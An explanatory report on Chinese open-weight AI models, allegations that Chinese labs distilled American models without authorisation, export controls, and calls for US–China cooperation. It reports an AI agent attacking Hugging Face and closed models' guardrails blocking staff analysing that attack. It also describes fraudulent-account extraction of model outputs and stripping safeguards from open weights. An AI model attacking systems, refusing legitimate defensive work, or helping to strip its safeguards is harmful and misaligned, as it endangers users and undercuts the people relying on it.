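# Chinese open-weight AI models and US frontier labs: market effects, distillation allegations, export controls and cooperation

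## Background: open weights, distillation and the companies involved

Since January 2025, Chinese companies have published a series of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) that anyone can download and run. They compete with models that American companies sell only as an online service, and they usually cost much less to use. American companies and US government agencies accuse several of the Chinese developers of training their models partly on text that American models produced. The Chinese government rejects the accusation as "groundless", according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). The US government has also tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Some observers argue that the two countries will have to cooperate on the risks of AI regardless of what they do about trade.

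### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict text well (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

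An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights file on the internet. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, or in a cloud the developer has licensed, and customers send requests and receive answers.

A user who downloads a model's weights can run it on private machines so that no data leaves the building, which matters to hospitals, banks and others with confidential records. The user can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives two examples: the screen maker BOE built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open-weight models, and a Singaporean programme adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Users can also make changes the developer would not want, such as training a model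 to stop refusing to help with cyberattacks.

The third use is resale. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that few people own the hardware for the largest models, which can cost millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Most users therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which need not be the developer. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

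Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can suspend a customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model, but downloaded copies of open weights keep working even if the developer deletes the download page. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models, and Washington could forbid American companies to use them, but neither could recall the copies already downloaded.

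"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", although many people use the two interchangeably. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, define an open-source model as one released with its code and training data as well as its parameters. Researchers and standards bodies still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose for a model to count as open source. Most of the Chinese releases in dispute are open-weight, and People's Daily concedes that "open source", when applied to AI, mainly means open weights.

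Licences can further restrict what users may do with a model. K3's licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company sells access to models as a service and its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", a choice Willison approves of.

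Outsiders can look for traces of another model in K3's behavior, but without its training data they cannot directly check whether it was distilled from one. The weights do not list the texts used to train it.

### Tokens, programming interfaces and the stages of training

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Developers set prices per million tokens and usually charge more for output than for input. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max at $2 and $6 for customers outside China, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. At these prices, a programming job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 costs 90 cents on K3 and 52 cents on Qwen3.8-Max. These costs add up when customers run agents, programs in which a model works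 through a long task by itself and may make hundreds of such calls.

Agents and other software use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A request and its response are called an exchange, and American labs count exchanges when they report how heavily someone has distilled their models.

Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (36 trillion tokens for the Qwen-based system in Singapore, according to People's Daily). This stage takes most of the computing power and produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but is a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model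 attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that led to high scores.

Much recent post-training aims to improve reasoning. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace can be more useful to a competitor than the answer because it lays out a method that another model can learn to follow. Makers of closed models often hide the traces or show only a summary.

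### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a company that wants a small model to be good at arithmetic problems might ask a strong model what twelve pens cost if three cost £2. The teacher answers that twelve pens make four groups of three, and that four times £2 is £8. The company collects many thousands of such questions and worked answers, and trains its own model to produce the answers when given the questions. If the training goes well, the student can also solve problems that weren't in the collection.

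The company in this example distilled the teacher model without access to its weights, using only the text that any paying customer receives. Others can therefore distill a lab's model even if the lab keeps its weights private.

The simplest form of distillation is copying a teacher model's answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, describes others. The teacher can generate many tasks for the student model to practise on during reinforcement learning. It can also grade responses against a list of criteria, which replaces costly human judgement.

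Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic writes that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model began the present contest, distilled R1 into miniature versions for researchers with little computing power (New Atlas, *Trillion-dollar disruptor*, 2025). Even the US security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (quoted in Kobie, *What is AI distillation?*, 2026).

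The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission. Anthropic calls this an "attack" and the agencies call it "malicious", but both terms presume wrongdoing, which is still an open question. The more neutral term "unauthorised distillation" means training on the outputs of a rival's model against that model's terms of use. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but proxy services resell access to American models where the developers do not offer it. The agencies call these resellers "transfer stations".

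### The American companies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. All three sell access to their models through subscriptions for people and metered APIs for businesses, and keep the weights of their best models private. VKTR puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026 at roughly $100 billion a year. A free model of nearly the same quality is a direct threat, especially to these two companies, because access to models is most of what they sell. Google also earns revenue from search and advertising.

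The divide between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. Meta did much to popularise open weights when it released Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight families alongside their stronger closed models. Webster's claim that US companies keep "even their trailing models closed" is true of Claude and of the main GPT and Gemini lines, but not of the American industry as a whole.

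### The Chinese companies

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had built on computerised trading. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that in its early years the company was funded entirely by High-Flyer, had no plans to raise money and was committed to publishing all its models. DeepSeek has since turned to outside money. Liang gave a long talk to investors in May 2026, and a commentary that Sinocism translated treats the change as a break with his old principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". DeepSeek released previews of its V4 model in April 2026.

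Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and its Qwen models are one product among many. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded and runs, makes the Kimi models and sells subscriptions and API access. In November 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger model than its earlier K3. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series and launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026. MiniMax and StepFun are Shanghai start-ups. Xiaomi, best known for phones and electric cars, publishes the MiMo model family. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the US agencies' advisory of September 2026 accuses all of these seven companies except Xiaomi of unauthorised distillation.

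These companies can still earn money after giving away the weights. A customer who could in theory host K3 will often prefer to pay Moonshot to do it. Developers who build on Qwen may rent Alibaba's cloud servers. Moonshot can also earn money through its licence, which requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* predicts that these agreements will include a share of the revenue, and that companies that use K3 only internally will still pay nothing.

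### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Liang has given the most idealistic explanation for open release. In remarks quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Liang argues that any advantage from keeping a model closed will be short-lived because competitors catch up, and that a company's lasting asset is a team that knows how to innovate. On this view, DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing code and papers. Liang calls open release "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one" and says engineers take pride in being followed.

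Other companies talk more about customers. When Alibaba and MiniMax announced new open releases in August 2026, they said they wanted to cut costs and remove barriers for developers. Webster adds a motive that start-ups have less reason to advertise, which is to attract investors and talented staff. The attention DeepSeek won with R1 showed its competitors that an open release can do this.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks US chip export controls make open weights more attractive to Chinese labs but don't fully explain their preference for them. The controls have restricted the labs' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and a lab with too few chips struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its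 computing capacity. Chan told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have built.

The Chinese government supports open-weight releases, up to a point. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and official media present the releases as a gift to poorer countries. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), for instance, contrasts them with a Western "oligopoly". But Xi also demanded in the speech that AI stay secure and controllable, and Webster reads the speech as evidence that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

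The commercial motives probably matter more than the idealistic ones. Liang made his remarks when a hedge fund paid DeepSeek's bills, and Moonshot wrote its licence expecting to earn money from its weights. If so, a developer that publishes its weights because it lacks chips and needs attention may publish less once it has both.

### Main dates

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which sets off a steep fall in US technology shares.
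- February 2026: three American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, disclose large-scale distillation of their models, as Just Security recounts.
- July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 and publishes its weights ten days later.
- September 2026: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issue their joint advisory on distillation, which MeriTalk dates to September 8.
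- November 2026: the US Commerce Department issues a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

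## Four positions: restrict access, compete with open models, defend distillation, negotiate

Most people in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models hold at least one of four positions. Some want the US to restrict Chinese labs' access to American chips and models. Others want the US to compete by building good open models. A third group sees nothing wrong with learning from a rival's outputs, and a smaller group puts negotiation over shared dangers first. Opinion only partly follows nationality. One Chinese state newspaper has quoted an American researcher in Moonshot's defence, and another has reprinted Elon Musk's attack on Anthropic.

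### Restrict: withhold both the chips and the outputs

The fullest case for restriction is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on two ways the contest with China might turn out. Anthropic argues that AI development depends on compute, or processing power. Skilled researchers, data and better algorithms matter too, but "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Companies in the US and allied countries make the best chips, and Washington limits what they may sell to China. By this reasoning Chinese labs should be falling well behind, but they remain close. Anthropic grants that their researchers are world-class but does not think talent can make up for missing chips. It believes the labs have kept up through loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. If Washington dealt with both, Anthropic argues, the US might secure a lead of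 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic supports its case for restricting access partly with statements from Chinese companies. It cites leading Chinese labs that name the chip shortage as a chief constraint on their models, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

Anthropic makes a separate, political argument for why an American lead matters. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and monitor minorities in Xinjiang. Anthropic says that repressing a population has until now required a great many people, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. The military argument relies on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, in April 2026. If a Chinese lab had built such a model before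 an American one, the Party would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that when rivals are level, companies rush out models without proper precautions and governments delay regulation for fear of losing ground.

Sceptics of chip controls argue that Chinese models have kept improving in spite of them. Anthropic responded to this argument in February 2026, when it first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said the labs' advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", so they do not show that Chinese engineers have found a way round the chip shortage. Extraction on that scale also requires advanced chips, so on this argument the labs' progress is a reason to tighten the controls. This answer to the sceptics works only if distillation contributes a great deal to models like K3.

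There is also a safety argument against distillation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with, say, biological weapons, but a model that another lab trains on Claude's answers does not inherit those safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can help a student model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one kind of task to another. If the lab then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use a model that has these abilities but lacks Claude's safeguards.

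OpenAI's complaint is more economic. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American labs had developed, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. When a rival sells the results of a company's research cheaply, the company has less incentive and less money to fund further research.

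The Trump administration took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that organisations "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WYSU (2026). Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American labs and help them build defences. He added that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as the defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

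In July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The three agencies behind the September joint advisory made the broader claim that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy (quoted in CyberScoop). If the agencies are right, a lab that lost access to the outputs of American models would have to find another way to develop its own.

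The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, favours restriction without going that far. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* focuses on whether distillation is authorised, and objects to systematic extraction by deception or by getting round access controls. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains, and warns that benchmark scores cannot separate those gains from the benefits of distillation.

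The accusing labs have a large financial stake in the dispute. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, linked the dispute to Anthropic's expected IPO and asked how well the company could defend its lead against Chinese competitors. Investors will pay less for a lead that a rival can copy. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against distillation partly because imitators could undercut their prices and take their customers. Chinese scholars emphasize such interests, and writers at Fudan University in Shanghai read Kratsios's memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Anthropic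 has the strongest motive to accuse, but it also has the most direct evidence, because it can see traffic on its own servers that its critics can't.

### Compete: build better open models

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the accusers have misjudged what Chinese labs can do. In *Kimi K3*, a post about Moonshot's July release published in his newsletter, Interconnects, before the weights were out, he wrote that if distillation from closed American models contributed at all, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought Moonshot was solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with a fraction of their money. He pointed to architectural changes that, by Moonshot's account, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. Anastasios Angelopoulos,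 who runs the model-ranking company Arena, similarly told The Information that K3 suggests Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models".

Lambert thinks American chips also helped Moonshot. In a podcast with Florian Brand, who tracks open models with him, he attributed part of the recent progress to them. He thinks smuggling, by which he means any way around the export restrictions, including the use of chips in Malaysia, has "massively increased" (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*). He believes Chinese labs now have a lot more compute than they had for their previous generation of models. On this account, chips matter more than Claude's outputs. A government that accepted Lambert's facts and still wanted to slow Chinese labs would focus on chip controls and treat distillation as a lesser problem.

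Lambert is much more worried about the harm Washington might do to Americans. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he predicts that Congress will not ban open models outright but may produce rules vague enough to expose anyone who uses a Chinese one to legal risk. University researchers and small companies would lose most. Replacing the Chinese models would take six months or more, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects. Chinese labs would probably keep abusing the APIs.

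Lambert and Brand add a security argument. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but those models' guardrails blocked the work, so they used GLM, a weaker Chinese model that allowed it. They argue that if the US took such models away from its own companies, attackers elsewhere would still have them.

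Lambert also thinks open models do more good than harm for now, because they lower the price of a given level of ability and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, criticizes open-weight models as "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees that they slow progress at the frontier, because thinner margins leave closed labs with less profit to invest in the next model. But he sees this as a benefit, because it gives more time to deal with the problems new capabilities bring.

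Still, Lambert wants the best models to stay closed for some months before open ones match them, and he wants American companies to keep making the best models. He asks the government to pay for evaluators who are independent of the companies, because developers have a motive to exaggerate what their models can do, and their competitors to exaggerate the danger. He also wants labs to stop intruders from extracting hidden reasoning traces, but he would call such extraction "jailbreaking or abuse" and keep the word "distillation" for a technique that nearly everyone in the field uses.

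The competitive remedy is to give Americans better open models to build on. In July 2026 Lambert and Brand named several American companies that were releasing or promising open models, including Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection, but placed none of them in the leading group. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* identifies one obstacle in the American labs' own terms of use, which forbid start-ups to train competing models on outputs from GPT or Claude. The same start-ups may lawfully learn from Kimi. If the distillation accusations are true, American know-how is reaching American start-ups through Chinese companies, and Sequoia says there is no direct, lawful route.

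Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has a more calculating reason for leaving distillation alone. Labs that rely on it to stay near the frontier may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off could give the US a short-term advantage but create a stronger rival. Xu doesn't think every Chinese lab needs distillation, since companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback that hurts independent labs most.

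This camp also has commercial interests. Brand works at Prime Intellect, an American company that runs GLM for its own staff. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Lambert notes that its latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, which would save money if they could lawfully distill GPT or Claude.

### Defend: learning from outputs is normal practice

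Chinese officials and Moonshot's supporters mostly deny that developers used distillation to build the models in question. Western engineers are more likely to say that it would be no scandal if they had. People often make the two claims together, but either could be true without the other.

China's official denials are short. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the White House's charge a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. In September, the Commerce Ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

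*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (Hu, 2026), a longer rebuttal in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the accusation against K3 amateurish in its headline and compares distillation to copying homework, which it says never earned anyone top marks. Hu relies on Lambert's praise of Moonshot and on the technical details the company published. He also quotes Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who regards K3 as an original architecture built from scratch. Hours after Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Hu sees this as a familiar routine in which Washington presents itself as a victim before it strikes. Shen quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who responded with a mocking joke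 about the short time between Fable 5's release and K3's.

The claim that distillation is normal practice has support outside China as well as within it. Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a widely adopted way of compressing models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk under oath whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that AI companies generally distil one another. Pressed for a yes, he said "Partly". *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects piece that reproduces the exchange, adds that most start-ups and research groups smaller than xAI have very likely done some distillation too.

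An engineer at the American start-up Zyphra writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the company distils because hiring people to write training examples is slow and expensive. The engineer adds that Chinese labs probably distil for the same reason and could hire experts at home if they had to. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 published a method for training one neural network to imitate another, and Gergely Orosz, an engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, have also defended learning from a model's outputs as ordinary practice.

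Defenders of distillation often compare it to a car maker buying a rival's car and taking it apart to study how the parts fit together. Hardly anyone calls that theft, and the car maker still has to design and build its own car. Defenders say a lab that pays for Claude's answers and learns from them is doing much the same.

SCSP and Anthropic would object to the word "pays". Anthropic alleges that the resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and a customer who signs up for Claude agrees not to use it to build a competitor. To match their account, the manufacturer would have to get the car under a false name after promising never to open the bonnet. A defender of distillation can reply that the promise is the problem, since a car company that tried to impose one could expect little sympathy. The comparison therefore helps most people see what they already believe about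 the terms of use, but it doesn't establish whether those terms deserve respect.

Tian also charges that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". The phrase goes back to Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of growing rich behind tariffs and then preaching free trade to countries that wanted to do the same. Applied to AI, the argument is that the American labs trained their models on huge quantities of writing whose authors had not agreed to it, and now ask governments to stop others from training on the output of those models.

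The usual example is Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors. They accused the company of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). After Anthropic made its first accusations, Musk, whose company competes with it, wrote that Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

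The ladder argument is strong as a charge of hypocrisy, but it does less to show that unauthorised distillation is acceptable. Someone who thinks book authors were wronged may think Anthropic has been wronged too. A defender of distillation would have to argue that learning from both books and Claude's outputs was always acceptable. Tian doesn't argue this, but insists that Chinese companies have used lawful data and accuses Anthropic of misusing other people's data.

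The defenders of distillation have clear interests at stake. Chinese developers save some of the cost of training, and they face sanctions if the accusations are accepted. The Chinese government wants to protect its national industry, and state newspapers reflect that in their coverage. Small Western labs that distil from American models benefit as long as nobody enforces the terms of service.

### Negotiate: a race makes both sides less safe

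People who want talks share Anthropic's fear of a close race but draw a different conclusion from it. If a close race leads both countries to cut corners on safety, one country could try to get further ahead, but the other may then speed up. The two could instead agree on precautions that both will keep. Neither an American lead nor Chinese self-reliance would protect either country from every accident in the other's labs.

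Well-known scientists in both countries hold this position. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University belong to a group of Western and Chinese researchers who have met since 2023 to develop common proposals. In Beijing in March 2024, they signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories compared the task to the coordination that helped prevent nuclear war.

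Others favor cooperation for different reasons. Tian told Chen and Zhang that the dispute over distillation shows the need for a global framework that separates legitimate innovation from malicious infringement. Guo ended his rejection of the White House's charge by urging the US to choose a course "conducive to sci-tech exchanges and cooperation". Lambert sees "a much higher need for coordination" because he expects open models to eventually cross every important capability threshold, regardless of the law. Three, six or nine months' warning is very little time to prepare. He means coordination across the whole AI community, though, and does not propose a treaty with Beijing.

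Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but says they have the best prospects while the US holds a large lead. It doubts that concern about safety in China has much changed what the labs do. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's condition is that the US stop trying to contain China's technology. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip controls before talking, but those controls are part of the containment Beijing wants ended. Someone who puts shared risk first has reason to reject both conditions, because the race continues while each side waits for the other to meet its terms.

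Academic researchers like Russell and Yao have a smaller financial stake in the outcome than the labs do, but they cannot bind anyone to an agreement. The governments are less impartial, since China would gain from any bargain that increased its supply of chips, and the US has little to gain from limits that fall hardest on whoever is ahead.

### How the positions combine

Many of the people above combine these positions. Lambert wants good American open models, an end to abuse of the APIs and more coordination. Tian defends distillation and asks for global rules on it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) distinguishes ordinary distillation from the use of fraudulent accounts to access American models at massive scale. Such access can be restricted without necessarily harming ordinary distillation. Kratsios has left room for such a policy by calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of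 making open models.

According to Lambert and Brand, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, believes distillation is becoming more important because a strong American model can grade a Chinese model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This is close to the accusers' view of the facts, but Thompson would make it illegal for a lab's terms of use to forbid distillation, which is further than most defenders go. Lambert likes this proposal but thinks Thompson's premise about the growing importance of distillation is wrong. He worries that people who fear China will adopt the premise and ignore the proposal.

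Some combinations of these positions don't work. The US cannot bar its companies from using Chinese weights and also have them build on those weights until American ones are good enough. Nor can it easily put ending chip controls up for negotiation while treating those controls as the source of its bargaining strength. But open American models are compatible with both chip controls and talks with China.

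What divides these people is partly fact and partly value, and someone can change their mind about one question without changing it about the next:

- **The market (fact).** Have Chinese open models taken much business from the closed labs, or mainly pushed prices down? Lambert expects them to squeeze the labs' margins, while Anthropic says businesses have adopted them more slowly than closed models.
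- **Who distilled whose models (fact).** Anthropic and the US agencies name companies and describe campaigns. Beijing rejects the charge entirely, and the accusation about K3 is the most disputed.
- **How much distillation contributes (fact).** The agencies call it the core of Chinese strategy and Lambert thinks its effect on K3 was small. Anthropic's defence of chip controls leans on the answer.
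- **Whether labs can prevent it (fact).** Kratsios expects defences to improve until distilled models become unreliable. Lambert expects the abuse to go on even under legal penalties.
- **Whether it is wrong, and what the law says (value and law).** SCSP draws the line at deception. Defenders ask why labs that trained on other people's writing may forbid anyone to train on theirs.
- **Whether Chinese open models are a security risk (fact and value).** Anthropic fears that anyone can strip out their safeguards. Lambert thinks the present danger is exaggerated, and that defenders need the models as much as attackers do.
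- **Whether export controls work (fact).** Anthropic thinks they have held Chinese labs back and would do more without the loopholes. Xu's argument about the crutch applies to chips too, since a country that cannot buy them has more reason to learn to make them.
- **Whether the US can restrict China and cooperate with it (fact and value).** Anthropic thinks a wide lead would make talks more productive. Beijing wants containment to stop. People who fear the race more than they fear losing it would start talking now.

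## How far Chinese open models have changed the market

### The sell-off of January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell almost 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, writes that investors were reacting to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell 17% too. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* puts the total loss across the market at about $1 trillion.

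Nvidia's chips are among the biggest costs of building a frontier model. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Elon Musk's xAI, by comparison, had put 100,000 of the more advanced H100s into a single cluster. Investors inferred that labs could manage with far fewer chips than they were ordering, which would reduce Nvidia's sales and make many planned data centres unnecessary.

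Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, publicly disagreed the same day. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that people often use more of a resource in total when technology lets them use it more efficiently. That depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost of an AI task falls by 90%, total spending rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks. Kahn gave a further reason to expect demand for chips to hold up. Reasoning models like R1 give better answers when they do more computing per question, so they need chips long after training ends.

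The Nasdaq 100 recovered its losses within days. A year later, Sherwood News reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 60% since the sell-off, Broadcom's 65% and Google's 75%. Spending on computing power also rose. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to future computing, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

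The investors who expected labs to need fewer chips were wrong. Nadella was right that total AI use would rise, but DeepSeek's efficiency may have had little to do with the increase. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, agents for programming and office work. Customers were paying a lot for abilities that models did not have in January 2025.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

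Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that V3 had cost about $6 million to train. Sherwood News, like many others, attributes that figure to R1, but it comes from the V3 technical report, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, a month before R1.

DeepSeek measured the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). It counted 2,664,000 GPU-hours to produce the base model, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2,788,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour, which put the total cost at $5.576 million. The work would take about eight weeks on 2,000 chips.

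The arithmetic is fine, but it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's report states that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. The sum also leaves out:

- staff pay;
- the cost of buying the chips, since DeepSeek priced them as if it had rented them by the hour;
- the additional training that turned V3 into R1;
- the cost of running the model for users.

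So $5.6 million is roughly what another company would have paid to repeat the training run if it already knew exactly what to do. Investors compared that figure with the entire budgets of American labs. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Huxiu, but that covered experiments and serving customers as well as training. The cost of a single final training run at an American lab would also be small compared with the lab's annual spending.

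Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 H100s. Kahn reports that many researchers also doubted DeepSeek's 2,000-chip claim. But Wang's claim and the $5.6 million figure could both be true, because his claim is about how many chips DeepSeek had and the figure is based on how many hours one training run took. US officials have since offered another explanation for the low cost of Chinese models, saying their developers saved money by distilling American ones (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

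### American companies that use Chinese models

By the summer of 2026, several American companies were openly using Chinese models. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch. He told reporters that it "just seems snappier" than Claude Fable, which costs more. He had already been using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar, documents and email. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to help cut costs, according to AsiaOne.

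Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, by training K3 further. It reports "state-of-the-art performance" on complex legal tasks and lower costs, according to Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service chatbot, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model "fast and cheap". In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives wrote to Airbnb asking it to explain its use of Chinese models.

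Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an incentive to collect such stories, and Krikorian is a public advocate of open models. But the companies described their choices themselves. Most of the cases, apart from Harvey's, involve routine work. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads, told AsiaOne that more than 90% of users don't need Anthropic's best models, only "something good enough". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive, automated tasks.

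Reliability may be another reason to switch. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers until the department lifted them. A company running GLM on its own machines could have kept working.

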